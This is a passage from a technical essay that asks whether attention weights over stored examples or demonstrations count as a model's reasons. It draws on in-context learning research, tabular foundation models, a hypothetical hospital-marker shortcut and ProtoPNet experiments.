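With fixed scores, each added copy of the red example lowers the probability of green for every query. Copying both examples equally often should change nothing, and McCarter saw no visible change in that case. But when only the red example was copied, the probability of green rose for queries above zero. The copies must have changed the scores or the encodings, so a vote with fixed scores cannot describe this model.

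The test used two rows and a single run of the model, without the usual ensemble. Still, the result fits Nguyen and colleagues' finding that changing one label alters the influence of others. The same may be true of a vote read from layer 9, so correcting one patient's diagnosis could change the weights of all the other patients.

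## Attention to worked examples in language models

A language model can draw on stored examples in two ways. The prompt can contain worked examples, called demonstrations. For instance, it can show a film review followed by the word "negative", then a new review for the model to label. The model can also look up entries in an external datastore as it generates text.

Attention weights are harder to trace to individual examples in a language model than in a tabular model. TabPFN-3's decoder yields one averaged weight per training row, but a language model gives its weights to tokens, which are words or fragments of words, so a researcher must choose how to combine the weights within each demonstration. That choice can change which demonstration ranks highest. Suppose demonstration A has 40 tokens with a weight of 0.005 each, and demonstration B has four tokens with weights of 0.10, 0.02,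 0.02 and 0.01. A ranks higher by total weight (0.20 to 0.15), but B ranks higher by largest single weight (0.10 to 0.005).

There are also many sets of attention weights to choose from. GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, has 28 layers of 16 heads, so it computes 448 sets for every token it predicts. Information passes between earlier tokens before it reaches the last one. In most language models, a token can attend only to earlier tokens, so the label of the third demonstration can carry information from the first two but not from the fourth. A large weight on that label may therefore partly reflect the first demonstration.

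### Looking up examples in a datastore

The nearest-neighbour language model, which Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Generalization through Memorization*, avoids most of these difficulties. The model first reads a large collection of text and stores one entry for every token in it. The key is the model's encoding of the preceding text, and the value is the token that came next, which serves as the label. To predict the next token $y$ after a new text $x$, the model retrieves the entries whose keys are closest to its encoding $q$ of that text. It then mixes their weighted vote with its own prediction:

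$$p(y \mid x) = \lambda \sum_n a_n\,\mathbf{1}[y_n = y] + (1-\lambda)\,p_{\text{LM}}(y \mid x), \qquad a_n = \frac{\exp(-d(q,k_n))}{\sum_m \exp(-d(q,k_m))}$$

Here $d$ is a distance, and $\lambda$ is the vote's share of the mixture. In the main experiment, on 103 million tokens of Wikipedia text, $\lambda$ was 0.25 and the model retrieved 1,024 entries at a time. The vote reduced the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, from 18.65 to 16.12 without further training.

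The retrieved entries account for only part of the final probability. Suppose the vote gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.80 and the model alone gives it 0.40. With $\lambda = 0.25$, the final probability is $0.25 \times 0.80 + 0.75 \times 0.40 = 0.50$. The entries supply 0.20, or two fifths of the total. An entry for "Canberra" with an attention weight of 0.50 supplies 0.125, only a quarter of the total. The other 0.30 comes from the model's parameters and can't be attributed to a list of entries.

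The probability supplied by the entries also differs from the effect of retrieval. In this example, switching off retrieval lowers the probability of "Canberra" by 0.10, to 0.40. If the model alone had given "Canberra" 0.90, the mixture would be 0.875. The entries would still supply 0.20, but retrieval would have made the answer slightly less likely.

Wang, Song and colleagues later reported in *kNN-LM Does Not Improve Open-ended Text Generation* (2023) that mixing in the vote made predictions worse for most tokens of the same Wikipedia collection. The average improved because a minority of tokens became much easier to predict. In *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning* (2024), Geng, Zhao and Rush found that retrieval helped on tasks that depend on recall, but helped little when an answer required combining several facts, even if the model retrieved the right passages. In those cases, a user could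 read the relevant passages and still not learn how the model reached its answer.

### A proof for one attention layer

Language models have no built-in rule for combining the labels of the demonstrations in a prompt, so they have to learn any such rule in training. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *One-Layer Transformer Provably Learns One-Nearest Neighbor In Context*, proved that a very simple model can learn one. Each stored example is a single token that contains an input vector $x_n$ of length one and a label of +1 or −1. The query's token has a zero in place of the label. The model is one softmax attention step with fixed values, so its output is a weighted average of the labels.

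Training adjusts a single matrix that determines the scores, and the target for each query is the label of the nearest stored example. The loss is not convex, so gradient descent could in principle get stuck. Li and colleagues start from a matrix of zeros, except for one negative entry that discourages the query from attending to its own blank label. From this starting point, only two numbers matter during training. One controls the query's attention to itself, and the other, $\xi$, multiplies the similarity between inputs:

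$$\text{score}_n = \xi\, x_n \cdot x = \xi\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x_n - x\rVert^2\right)$$

As $\xi$ grows, the weight moves to the nearest example, as it does when the bandwidth of a kernel shrinks. The first theorem is that the loss converges to zero if the prompt has enough examples and the starting penalty is large enough. The second covers prompts unlike those in training, as long as the inputs still have length one and the labels are bounded. On these prompts the model also comes to behave like the nearest-neighbour rule, except when examples with different labels are almost equally close to the query.

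The proof shows that gradient descent can produce attention weights that identify the decisive example. But the training target was the nearest example's label, and each example fit into one token with a separate place for its label. A language model trained on ordinary text has neither advantage.

### How a demonstration collects in its label

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Label Words Are Anchors*, found that language models partly make up for the second difference. They studied GPT-J and the smaller GPT-2 XL on tasks such as judging film reviews and sorting news by topic. In the early layers, each demonstration's label word gathers information from the text before it. In the later layers, the model uses attention from the last token of the prompt to the label words to make its prediction.

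They tested this by blocking attention. When they stopped label words from attending to the demonstrations in the first five layers, the models' answers changed considerably. Blocking the same number of other tokens had little effect, as did blocking the label words in the last five layers. In the late layers, the last token's attention to the label words predicted the model's answer with an AUC of nearly 0.8.

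These results are a reason to look at the weights on label words instead of adding up the weights on every token. Information from different demonstrations can still mix, because a label word can also gather information from the demonstrations before its own.

### Reconstructing predictions from single heads

*Explaining Emergent In-Context Learning as Kernel Regression* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2023) proposed that language models average the labels of their demonstrations, weighted by similarity, as Nadaraya and Watson's estimator does. Its theorem assumes that the training text comes from a mixture of hidden Markov models, which produce text by moving between unseen states, and that each task starts in its own state. Under these assumptions, the ideal Bayesian prediction approaches a kernel regression over the demonstrations' labels as the number of demonstrations grows. Part of the error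 shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of that number, but another part depends on how far the task's text differs from the training text, and more demonstrations do not reduce it.

The theorem concerns an ideal predictor, and Han and colleagues call the correspondence between its kernel and softmax attention a "loose analogy". They therefore tested whether attention in GPT-J works as a vote over the labels. For each of the 448 heads, they took the largest attention weight from the last token to any token in each demonstration, including its label. They rescaled these weights to sum to one, used them to weight each demonstration's vote for its label, and measured how often the result matched GPT-J's answer.

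| Task | Match with GPT-J, best head for the task (%) | Match with GPT-J, best head overall (%) | GPT-J's accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 86.4 | 81.7 | 80.5 |
| Film reviews (Rotten Tomatoes) | 83.6 | 71.4 | 67.1 |
| Hateful tweets | 76.8 | 74.0 | 53.9 |
| Offensive tweets | 76.8 | 74.0 | 54.2 |
| Ironic tweets | 73.2 | 64.2 | 51.9 |
| Whether one sentence implies another (MNLI) | 62.8 | 62.2 | 38.3 |

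The best heads are in the middle layers, around layers 16 to 21, as one would expect if earlier layers prepare the encodings and later ones pass on the result. On SST-2, the weights carry information. A vote weighted by the best head was right 78.9 per cent of the time, while votes weighted by similarities from two standard sentence encoders were right only 50.3 and 52.3 per cent of the time, close to chance. But on offensive tweets, the sentence encoders did slightly better than the head.

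The match rates are hard to interpret. Picking the best of 448 heads after seeing the results biases the rate upward, and the single best head overall does worse on every task. GPT-J is also close to chance on the three tweet tasks. A model that cannot do a task may repeat whichever label is more common in the prompt, and almost any vote would then agree with it. Comparing each head with an equally weighted vote would show whether its attention weights predict the model's output better than the label counts alone.

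Even a close match leaves out much of the attention. On average, most of GPT-J's attention went to the last few tokens of the query, especially in the first three layers, and much of the rest went to the first tokens of the prompt and to the label words. Rescaling the weights on the demonstrations hides how small their combined share may be. Readers can use the rescaled weights to see which demonstration ranked first, but not how much the demonstrations mattered compared with everything else.

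### Demonstrations with random labels

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) replaced the demonstrations' labels at random and tested 12 models, including GPT-3. Accuracy usually fell by no more than 5 percentage points, whereas it would have fallen to chance if the models only took a vote of the labels. The researchers concluded that the demonstrations mainly showed the model what kind of text to expect, which labels were possible and how to format an answer. A model that can already judge a film review needs little more. Han and colleagues acknowledge that kernel regression cannot explain this result. It also cannot explain why the order of the demonstrations affects the answer, since a weighted average is the same in any order.

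The finding does not hold for all models. Wei, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, reversed the labels in the prompt, so that positive reviews were labelled negative. Small models mostly ignored the reversal, but the largest models followed it, and their accuracy against the true labels fell well below chance.

How much the labels matter also depends on the task. *DETAIL* replaced the usual label words with arbitrary letters, so that a model had to learn from the prompt what each letter meant. It then gave some of the 20 demonstrations the wrong letter.

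| Model and task | No wrong labels | 3 wrong labels | 6 wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, subjective or objective sentences | 72.2% | 65.5% | 58.8% |
| Vicuna-7B, SST-2 | 66.5% | 60.7% | 48.7% |
| Vicuna-7B, Rotten Tomatoes | 66.0% | 55.3% | 39.8% |
| GPT-3.5, SST-2 | 79.9% | 72.0% | – |
| GPT-3.5, Rotten Tomatoes | 90.1% | 78.8% | – |

Three wrong labels lowered GPT-3.5's score on the film reviews by about 8 to 11 points. So attention to the same demonstrations can mean different things. When the labels are arbitrary letters, the model needs the demonstrations' labels to answer, but when they are familiar words, a smaller model may attend to a demonstration and still take its answer mostly from its parameters.

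The order of the demonstrations also mattered in these tests. One wrongly labelled demonstration did less harm at the beginning or end of the prompt than in the middle. Reordering the demonstrations by estimated quality raised Vicuna's accuracy by 1.4 to 3.0 points.

### Tokens that attract attention but contribute little

Heavy attention on the first tokens of a prompt raises a different problem. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) called these tokens attention sinks in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*. Softmax weights must sum to one, so a head with no relevant tokens to attend to must still put its weight somewhere, and every later token can attend to the first ones. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) found in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* that these tokens have very short value vectors, so the weight on them adds almost nothing to the output. Kobayashi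 and colleagues had already seen the same pattern with BERT's separator token.

Deleting an attention sink can make its content seem more important than it is. When Xiao and colleagues made Llama-2-13B drop the first tokens of a long text and keep only the most recent ones, its perplexity rose from about 5 to more than 5,000. Keeping the original first tokens as well gave a perplexity of 5.40, and replacing them with four line breaks gave 5.60. The model needed tokens in those positions to receive attention weight, but their content hardly mattered.

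Sinks also make heads look more alike than they are. Suppose one head gives 0.80 of its weight to a sink, 0.12 to demonstration A and 0.08 to demonstration B, while a second head gives them 0.98, 0.012 and 0.008. Leaving out the sink and rescaling the other weights to sum to 1 gives A 60 per cent and B 40 per cent in both heads. Averaging the rescaled weights would then count the two heads equally, although the first gives the demonstrations ten times as much weight.

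### Replacing attention with a regression

*DETAIL* scores each demonstration without using attention weights. It builds on proofs that certain Transformers can perform gradient descent on the examples in their context, in effect fitting a small model as they run. *DETAIL* assumes that a language model does something similar to ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty $\lambda$ on large coefficients.

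The method runs the language model once and takes the encoding $m_n$ of the token just before each demonstration's label, from a middle layer. By then, much of the information in the demonstration should have reached that position, as Wang and colleagues' work on label words suggests. The method then fits coefficients $\beta$ that predict the labels $y_n$ from these encodings and applies the influence function to the fitted regression. Apart from a constant factor, the score of demonstration $n$ for query $q$ is

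$$s_{qn} = g_q^\top (M^\top M + \lambda I)^{-1} g_n, \qquad g_n = (m_n \cdot \beta - y_n)\,m_n + \lambda\beta,$$

where the rows of $M$ are the demonstrations' encodings and $g_q$ is the same expression for the query. A high score means that the demonstration should help the model get the query right. Compressing each encoding from 4,096 numbers to 1,000 with a random projection makes the calculation about ten times faster.

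The scores predict the effects of removing demonstrations fairly well. With 20 demonstrations from a news-sorting task with four topics, Llama-2-7B's accuracy was 36.0 per cent after the removal of ten at random, 14.5 per cent after the removal of the ten with the highest scores, and 52.5 per cent after the removal of the ten with the lowest scores.

The researchers also compared the scores with raw attention, which they summed over each demonstration's tokens. They gave five of 20 demonstrations wrong labels, used each method to remove the ten that seemed least useful, and measured accuracy on new queries.

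| Task | Ridge-regression score | Raw attention | Random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective or objective sentences | 74.7% | 62.7% | 65.4% |
| SST-2 | 60.7% | 46.0% | 46.9% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 55.5% | 48.8% | 45.7% |
| News topics | 41.2% | 35.0% | 37.9% |

Raw attention was no better than chance at choosing which demonstrations to remove. But the test measures whether demonstrations help, and an attention weight has no sign, so it cannot separate helpful demonstrations from harmful ones. A model may attend strongly to a wrongly labelled demonstration and get the query wrong because of it. The weight then correctly reflects the demonstration's influence but is a poor guide to whether to keep it. The regression score uses the true labels of 20 validation queries, which raw attention does not use.

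The regression may also not describe what a particular model does. Choosing ten demonstrations for GPT-3.5 by their Vicuna-7B scores raised GPT-3.5's accuracy by an average of 17.9 points over random choice. This is useful because GPT-3.5's internal encodings are not public, but scores that transfer so well between models may mostly identify demonstrations that are good for any model. In the comparison with TICDA, the same method did not predict removal effects at all on tabular models.

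### Learning how much each head should count

Cohen-Wang and colleagues, as mentioned earlier, learned a coefficient for each attention head from the effects of deletions. For a part $s$ of the context, such as a sentence, let $A_h(s)$ be the attention that head $h$ gives to its tokens, averaged over the tokens of the answer. The score is

$$\tau(s) = \sum_h \theta_h A_h(s).$$

The coefficients $\theta_h$ were fitted on 2,000 training texts. Each context was shortened 32 separate times by deleting a random half of its parts, on average. The coefficients were chosen so that the total score of the remaining parts would correlate with the log-odds of the original answer. This one-time training takes about as much compute as 64,000 runs of the model.

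The coefficients all start out equal, which is the same as averaging the heads, so any improvement comes from learning how much weight to give each head. The learned scores predicted the effects of deletions better than the average did for all three models tested. The difference was largest for Phi-3.5-mini, where in one example the average gave its highest score to a seemingly arbitrary token. Phi's most useful heads were mostly in the middle layers, while those of Llama-3.1-8B were spread throughout the model, so a rule such as using the middle layers would suit Phi better. Coefficients learned from general instructions worked about as well as those learned from the task itself.

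Other researchers have since adapted the idea. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) uses the attention of every head to predict the effect of blocking a region of an image, which in one model requires 1,152 numbers per region. In *Jevidence*, Cheng, Geuter and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to language models that choose among fixed answers without writing any text. They trained the coefficients on the effects of deleting one passage at a time, and added the attention from several tokens before the last. The scores then took only 2 to 7 per cent more time than the prediction itself.

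They also retrained Cohen-Wang and colleagues' method on four Gemma models and measured how often human annotators had marked the top-ranked passage as evidence. The last column shows results from only the heads in global layers, where a token can attend to everything before it, and excludes layers where a token can attend back no more than 1,024 tokens.

| Model | All heads | Global heads only |
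|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 34.8% | 57.1% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 27.7% | 41.5% |
| Jeff-1.1-Medium | 43.3% | 64.4% |
| Jeff-1.1-Large | 38.2% | 54.9% |

Learning the coefficients evidently doesn't remove the need to choose the right heads, possibly because the training documents had only about 8 passages each, compared with 37 in the test. A head that can reach all of a short document may miss the start of a long one. Even raw attention can do well with suitable heads. Cheng and colleagues report that an untrained sum over the global heads, read from the last four tokens of the prompt, was competitive on the Gemma 4 models.

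They make clear that their test measures relevance to the question rather than faithfulness, so a passage can count whether or not it influenced the model. Their method ranked a human-marked passage first more often than deletion did on 20 of 24 models, although it was trained on targets that came from deletion. It still found the marked evidence when the model's answer was wrong, and when the researchers put a wrong figure into a question about a financial report, which made deletion do much worse. This stability helps someone checking an answer, but it could mislead someone asking why the model went wrong, because the passage that misled the model may not be the one that contains the right answer.

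### What the model already knows

Deletion is also a questionable standard when the model's parameters contain the same information as the prompt. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) compares how four methods, most of them based on deletion, rank passages before and after a model is fine-tuned on related material. For Llama 3 8B, agreement between the two rankings was only 0.36 to 0.43, on a scale where 1 means identical. A passage can support the answer and still score near zero because the model can now answer without it.

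Trinh and colleagues call such scores unfaithful. That seems too strong for a user who wants to know what the text in the prompt changed, since removing it does change little. But the scores are a poor guide to which passages support the answer. Trinh and colleagues also tried to use the scores to tell whether information came from the prompt or the model's parameters, and none of the four methods could do so reliably.

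Labelled demonstrations raise the same difficulty. Suppose a hospital puts five past cases of chest pain into a prompt, and the model diagnoses a sixth patient correctly. If it would have given the same diagnosis without the five cases, each case has a removal effect of about zero, however much attention its label received. Testing this requires running the prompt with no cases. Deleting them one at a time is not enough, because the diagnosis can stay the same when a remaining case provides similar information, as it did with the two copies of patient A's record.

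## Whether the attended examples are the model's reasons

A tool that lists the stored patients with the largest attention weights invites the user to treat the list as the model's reasons for a diagnosis. The case for doing so has three premises:

1. The model computes its prediction from the stored examples it attends to.
2. The attention weights rank those examples by how much they contribute.
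3. Whatever contributes most to the computation is the model's reason.

If all of these are true, the examples at the top of the list are the model's reasons.

The premise about ranking is easier to repair than the other two. It fails when a patient with a smaller attention weight has a larger removal effect, or when a prototype with a smaller weight adds more to a class score. But anyone who can compute removal effects or contributions can rank the examples by those instead, and the argument's conclusion then applies to the new list.

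### Whether the encoder settles the class first

The attended examples may not be the reasons for the model's prediction. The encoder might determine the class, and the attention step might then only collect stored examples of that class. The examples would then be like precedents that a judge looks up after deciding a case, which are real and cited in the judgment but did not determine the outcome.

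The prototypes that ProtoAttend attends to may well not be the reasons for its predictions, since it is almost as accurate without them. Its encoder was trained on labelled pictures, so its parameters already contain the information needed to recognise a sandal.

TabPFN-3 cannot skip its stored examples in this way. It was trained on synthetic tables, where "ill" and "well" had no fixed meaning. If a hospital swapped the two labels throughout its table, the right answer for every new patient would also swap, and the stored labels would be the model's only evidence of the change. However, the layers before the decoder could still determine the predicted class, using the stored examples in ways that the decoder's attention weights do not reflect.

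Gong, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Depth Help?*, followed 105,801 predictions from 272 datasets through the 24 layers of TabPFN-3's main Transformer. After each layer, they passed the encodings to the model's own decoder and recorded the class it predicted.

| Course of the predicted class | Share of predictions |
|---|---|
| Final class at the tenth layer, at most one change in all 24 layers | 72.2% |
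| Final class at the tenth layer, more than one change | 15.8% |
| Another class at the tenth layer, final class at the fourteenth | 5.3% |
| The same wrong guess at the final class at the tenth and fourteenth layers | 5.8% |
| Any other course | 1.0% |

72.2 per cent of predictions reach their final class early and keep it. The share is 86.3 per cent on the easiest third of the datasets and 54.2 per cent on the hardest third. For most patients, the class may be fixed long before the final vote.

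But each of these early predictions is also a vote, because the decoder compares the query with the stored rows and averages their labels whichever layer the encodings come from. The result therefore shows that votes at the tenth and last layers usually have the same winner, as one would expect in easy cases. Gong and colleagues divided each query's distance to the nearest example of another class by its distance to the nearest example of its own class. The median ratio was 1.52 for the early, stable predictions and 0.81 for those that changed most erratically across layers. When nearly all of a patient's neighbours have the same disease, 24 successive votes can agree even if none of them is redundant.

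Gong and colleagues also predicted the class from the query's encoding without a vote. For each layer, they trained a linear classifier on half of the queries in a dataset and tested it on the other half. After the third layer, the classifier's accuracy averaged 82.2 per cent over 72 datasets, compared with 80.4 per cent for the vote. After the last layer, the vote was more accurate, averaging 87.4 per cent to the classifier's 85.6 per cent.

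This is better evidence for the objection, because the query's encoding evidently separates the classes early. But the linear classifier learned the classes from the labels of other queries. A linear classifier trained on the raw features would also get many patients right, but that would not show that the raw features had already settled the diagnosis. The same caution applies to TabICLv2, where Biloš and colleagues found that a similar classifier was right 81.2 per cent of the time before the main Transformer had run.

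Gong and colleagues also trained linear classifiers on the blend of value vectors that attention produces in each layer. On 105 datasets with at least three classes, these classifiers were right 71.8 per cent of the time at the third layer. With uniform attention weights, which give every query the same blend, accuracy averaged 33.4 per cent. Attention to stored rows therefore seems to supply information about the class many layers before the decoder does.

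A defender of the list can reply that users receive a probability as well as a class, and that the probability keeps changing in the later layers. Between the tenth layer and the last, the average log loss of the vote fell from 0.402 to 0.284, so the typical probability for the correct class rose from about 67 to 75 per cent. The final weights determine the probability users receive exactly, even when an earlier vote would have given the same class.

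The reply leaves open which examples belong on the list. Gong and colleagues looked separately at 60 datasets in which nearly all predictions settle early. For the early, stable predictions in these datasets, 69.2 per cent of the total movement of the queries' encodings came after the tenth layer. The decoder's weights depend on the encodings, so patient A might have had the largest weight at the tenth layer and patient B at the last, with both voting "ill". The researchers did not compare the weights at these two layers. If they differ much, the final list describes the last vote exactly but is only one of several lists that would have produced the same diagnosis.

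### Changing the stored labels

A more direct test is to change only a stored label and see whether the prediction changes. Suppose we change patient A's label from "ill" to "well". If attention selects patients for their resemblance to the query and ignores their labels, A keeps its weight of 0.40, which now counts toward "well". If the earlier layers have already determined the prediction "ill" and attention only picks out patients with that label, A loses its weight, perhaps to B.

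| Stored patient | Original weight | After relabelling A, if weights follow resemblance | After relabelling A, if weights follow a settled class |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 (ill) | 0.40 (well) | 0 (well) |
| B | 0.25 (ill) | 0.25 (ill) | 0.65 (ill) |
| C | 0.20 (well) | 0.20 (well) | 0.20 (well) |
| D | 0.10 (well) | 0.10 (well) | 0.10 (well) |
| E | 0.05 (well) | 0.05 (well) | 0.05 (well) |
| **Vote for "ill"** | **0.65** | **0.25** | **0.65** |

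Swapping every label at once would be less informative, because it can show that a model depends on the stored labels but not where it uses them. A model that treats class names as interchangeable would swap its prediction whether it had determined the class in an early layer or in the last vote. Relabelling has no effect in ProtoAttend, so a researcher would have to replace the stored pictures instead.

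Even relabelling A alone is hard to interpret, because the new label also enters the earlier layers. These might then favour "well", and the prediction would follow the label even though attention was only collecting examples. The researcher should therefore record A's weight as well as the prediction. They could also do a second run in which the earlier layers receive the new label but the decoder still counts A as ill. If the weights ignore labels, the vote stays at exactly 0.65, so any change must have come through the earlier layers.

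Nguyen and colleagues came closest to this test in their work on regression, where fixed weights explained most, but not all, of the variation in predictions when the labels changed. They also describe a version that shuffles the labels among the stored rows and checks whether the prediction remains equally sensitive to each row's label. Because tabular models rescale labels, this check needs the same correction as the paper's main measure. Other label-change tests on regression models should also apply the correction, or compare the predictions themselves.

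For classification, the most suggestive evidence is Alparslan's experiment with TabPFN-3.5. Adding one row with a contrary label greatly increased the attention weight on other rows with that label. We would expect this if the earlier layers had come to favour that class and attention then gave more weight to examples of it. But the new row added features as well as a label, and Alparslan chose it for its large effect.

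Biloš and colleagues changed labels on a larger scale in their attacks on three tabular models. Besides the attack on central rows, they tried injecting labels at the class centres, which lowered average accuracy by at most 0.3 points, and targeting the boundaries between classes, which lowered it by 1.2 to 1.7 points. These averages can't distinguish the two accounts, because a vote among many similar patients also withstands a few wrong labels, and accuracy does not show whether the predictions that changed were those in which the altered rows had large weights.

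Language models raise a further difficulty because their labels are usually familiar words. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) describes experiments that consistently replaced each correct label with a wrong one, such as "non-hate" for "hate", in both the demonstrations and the test questions. A model could do well only by adopting the new meaning. Random labels do not test this because they contain no new rule to learn. On tasks that require understanding the text in the prompt, all the models learned the changed labels.

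One of these models, Mamba2, is a state-space model, which carries information forward in a running summary of the text without attending back to earlier tokens. Since a model without attention can pass the test, a prediction that follows the demonstrations' labels shows that the model uses the demonstrations, but not that attention weights would identify which ones it used.

The premise that TabPFN-3's predictions come from attended examples is safe if it covers attention in every layer, but less secure if it covers only the patients at the top of the decoder's list. None of these experiments establishes whether the decoder selects those patients because they resemble the query or because they have the label that the earlier layers already favour.

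### Reasons that explain and reasons that justify

Even if the label-change test confirmed that the listed examples determined the prediction, whether they are the model's reasons would depend on what a reason is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) distinguishes normative reasons, which favour or help to justify an action, from explanatory reasons, which explain why someone did it. Othello kills Desdemona because he falsely believes she has been unfaithful. His belief explains the killing but does not justify it.

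The entry also describes motivating reasons, the considerations a person acts on. Othello's motivating reason is the supposed infidelity itself. On most accounts, a person can act for such a reason only if they at least believe it. Attention weights can't show that a diagnostic network has beliefs, so they could establish at most an explanatory reason.

The third premise therefore claims much less than it seems to. If a clerk mislabelled patient A as ill, A's record may fully explain the outcome of the vote but give a doctor no grounds to accept the diagnosis. A doctor who asks for the model's reasons usually wants to know whether to trust the prediction, and needs to judge separately whether the listed cases support it.

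Examples from philosophy also show why the whole list shouldn't be read as reasons for the prediction. Someone might decide to vacuum early in the morning even though it will disturb a considerate neighbour. They may take the disturbance into account, but it counts against vacuuming and is not why they do it. Similarly, patient C is third on the list of five, with a weight of 0.20, but voted against the diagnosis. An accurate display would show C as evidence against the diagnosis.

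The fact that patient A was ill explains a new patient's diagnosis only together with some fact about how the two patients are alike. The list of attended examples includes patient A's illness but doesn't show how the patients are alike, so it gives only part of the explanation.

### The hospital marker

A hypothetical model diagnoses lung disease from scans by a weighted vote over stored scans. Each scan has a small letter in the corner, N if it came from North Hospital and S if it came from South Hospital. North treats many serious cases, so most of its stored scans are labeled "ill". The encoder has learned to detect the letters, and each stored scan's score is the sum of a part for similar tissue and a part for a matching letter.

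A new scan arrives from North. Its tissue looks more like that of South's healthy patients.

| Stored scan | Label | Score from tissue | Score from marker | Weight with the marker | Weight without the marker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North 1 | ill | 0 | 3 | 0.44 | 0.13 |
| North 2 | ill | 0 | 3 | 0.44 | 0.13 |
| South 1 | well | 1 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.37 |
| South 2 | well | 1 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.37 |
| **Vote for "ill"** | | | | **0.88** | **0.27** |

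The list of weights is accurate. The two North scans supply the whole vote for illness, and deleting either one lowers that vote from 0.88 to 0.79. If someone changed both their labels to "well", the prediction would change to "well" too. But the new scan matched them because of the letter in the corner, and the list doesn't show this. A radiologist who saw two pictures of diseased lungs on the list would naturally search the new scan for the same disease.

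A test can reveal this only if it changes the query. Removing or relabeling stored scans is not enough, because those scans do determine the diagnosis. Erasing the N lowers the vote for illness to 0.27 and reverses the diagnosis. An empty corner might be unlike anything in the encoder's training data, so a careful researcher would also replace the N with an S. South's scans would then gain the three points, and the vote for illness would fall to 0.02.

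The marker may still be useful evidence. If North receives sicker patients, a scan from North is more likely to show disease, and using the letter may make the model more accurate. But the radiologist asked what the lungs show, and the model's answer is based on where the patient went. If the radiologist already knows that North treats serious cases, the model's answer counts that fact a second time. The model also can't use this clue at a third hospital that marks its scans with a different letter.

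### Explaining the similarity score

Feature attribution, which divides a model's output among the features of its input, could provide the missing half of the explanation. Researchers usually apply it to the prediction, but here they would apply it to a stored example's similarity score. It would attribute all of North 1's score of 3 to the marker.

Explaining a single score can still mislead, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. If all the scans came from the same make of machine, and this added 10 points to every score, attribution would show the machine as the main source of North 1's similarity, although it has no effect on any weight. It is better to explain the difference between two scores. For example, North 1 scores two points higher than South 1 because the marker adds three points to the difference and the tissue subtracts one.

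One can also follow a feature through to the vote. Let $s_n$ be the score of stored example $n$, $a_n$ its attention weight and $y_n$ its label, with 1 for ill and 0 for well. If the stored encodings stay fixed, the vote $p$ responds to a small change in feature $x_j$ of the query at the rate

$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial x_j} = \sum_n a_n\,(y_n - p)\,\frac{\partial s_n}{\partial x_j}.$$

A feature therefore affects the prediction when it raises the scores of ill patients relative to those of well patients. If it raises all scores equally, it has no effect, because the terms $a_n(y_n-p)$ sum to zero.

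The formula describes only small changes. For the hospital marker, it gives a rate of 0.105 per point of score, so extrapolating over three points suggests an effect of about 0.31, but removing the marker changes the vote by 0.61. The rate is low because the vote is already close to its maximum. Measuring a large effect requires a large intervention, such as erasing the letter, or a method that adds up the response as the letter gradually fades.

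Real encoders do not keep tissue and markers in separate columns. Even with a linear encoder that applies the same matrix $W$ to both scans, the score is

$$q \cdot k_n = \sum_i \sum_j x_i\,(W^\top W)_{ij}\,x_{n,j},$$

with one term for every pair of features from the query $x$ and the stored example $x_n$. A matching letter contributes because it appears in both pictures, so an explanation has to point to both. In a deep encoder, there is no unique way to divide the score. TabPFN-3 adds another difficulty, since the encoding of a stored row also reflects its label and the other rows. An attribution of similarity is therefore a hypothesis that needs its own test, for example by erasing the features it names.

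### Matches that viewers cannot see

*This Looks Like That... Does it?* (Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in which something very close to the hospital marker case happened. It studied ProtoPNet, an image classifier that compares parts of a new picture with patches from training pictures. ProtoPNet classifies the picture from the resulting similarity scores and can show the user which patches matched. The scores are not attention weights, because they do not sum to one, but the network compares encodings in much the same way as attention does.

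The researchers trained the network on photographs of 200 species of bird. Before training, they heavily compressed the pictures of half the species, chosen at random, as JPEGs, which leaves faint traces. The traces had nothing to do with the birds, but they indicated which half of the species a picture belonged to. The researchers then tested the network on pictures with the same pattern of compression and on the originals. The table gives its accuracy with three different encoders.

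| Test pictures | ResNet-18 encoder | ResNet-34 encoder | VGG-19 encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed as in training | 80.19% | 82.14% | 81.08% |
| Originals | 44.75% | 46.12% | 49.60% |

The test pictures for half the species were the same in both rows, so the whole loss in accuracy came from the other half. If each half contained about the same number of pictures, accuracy on the species with compressed pictures fell by roughly 63 to 72 points. In the examples Hoffmann and colleagues show, the similarity scores also dropped sharply without the compression, and different prototypes scored highest. A user shown the matching patches would have seen similar-looking birds and no sign that compression mattered.

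Compressing training pictures of all species at random was a fairly effective remedy, because the traces then gave no information about the species. Accuracy on compressed and original pictures differed by less than two points, although the similarity scores still varied somewhat. If someone had noticed the markers, a hospital could likewise train its model on scans with the markers randomly exchanged.

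In another experiment, Hoffmann and colleagues added carefully chosen noise to pictures, changing each colour value by at most 3 per cent of its range. In one picture, the network had matched a stored patch of a bird's head to the new bird's head. After the change, it matched the patch to the bird's stomach, with a higher score. On 200 correctly classified pictures, the researchers could move at least one of the five strongest matches to an arbitrary place 99.5 per cent of the time with ResNet-18 and 93.0 per cent with ResNet-34. Training against such noise reduced these rates to 34.0 and 27.0 per cent but lowered accuracy by about 20 points.

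The noise experiment reveals less about ordinary use, because someone has to design the noise for each picture. The compression result is more worrying for hospitals, because compression differs between data sources without anyone intending it. In both experiments, Hoffmann and colleagues assumed, without testing human viewers, that people would judge the pictures to be alike before and after the change. That seems reasonable for the noise but less certain for heavy compression.

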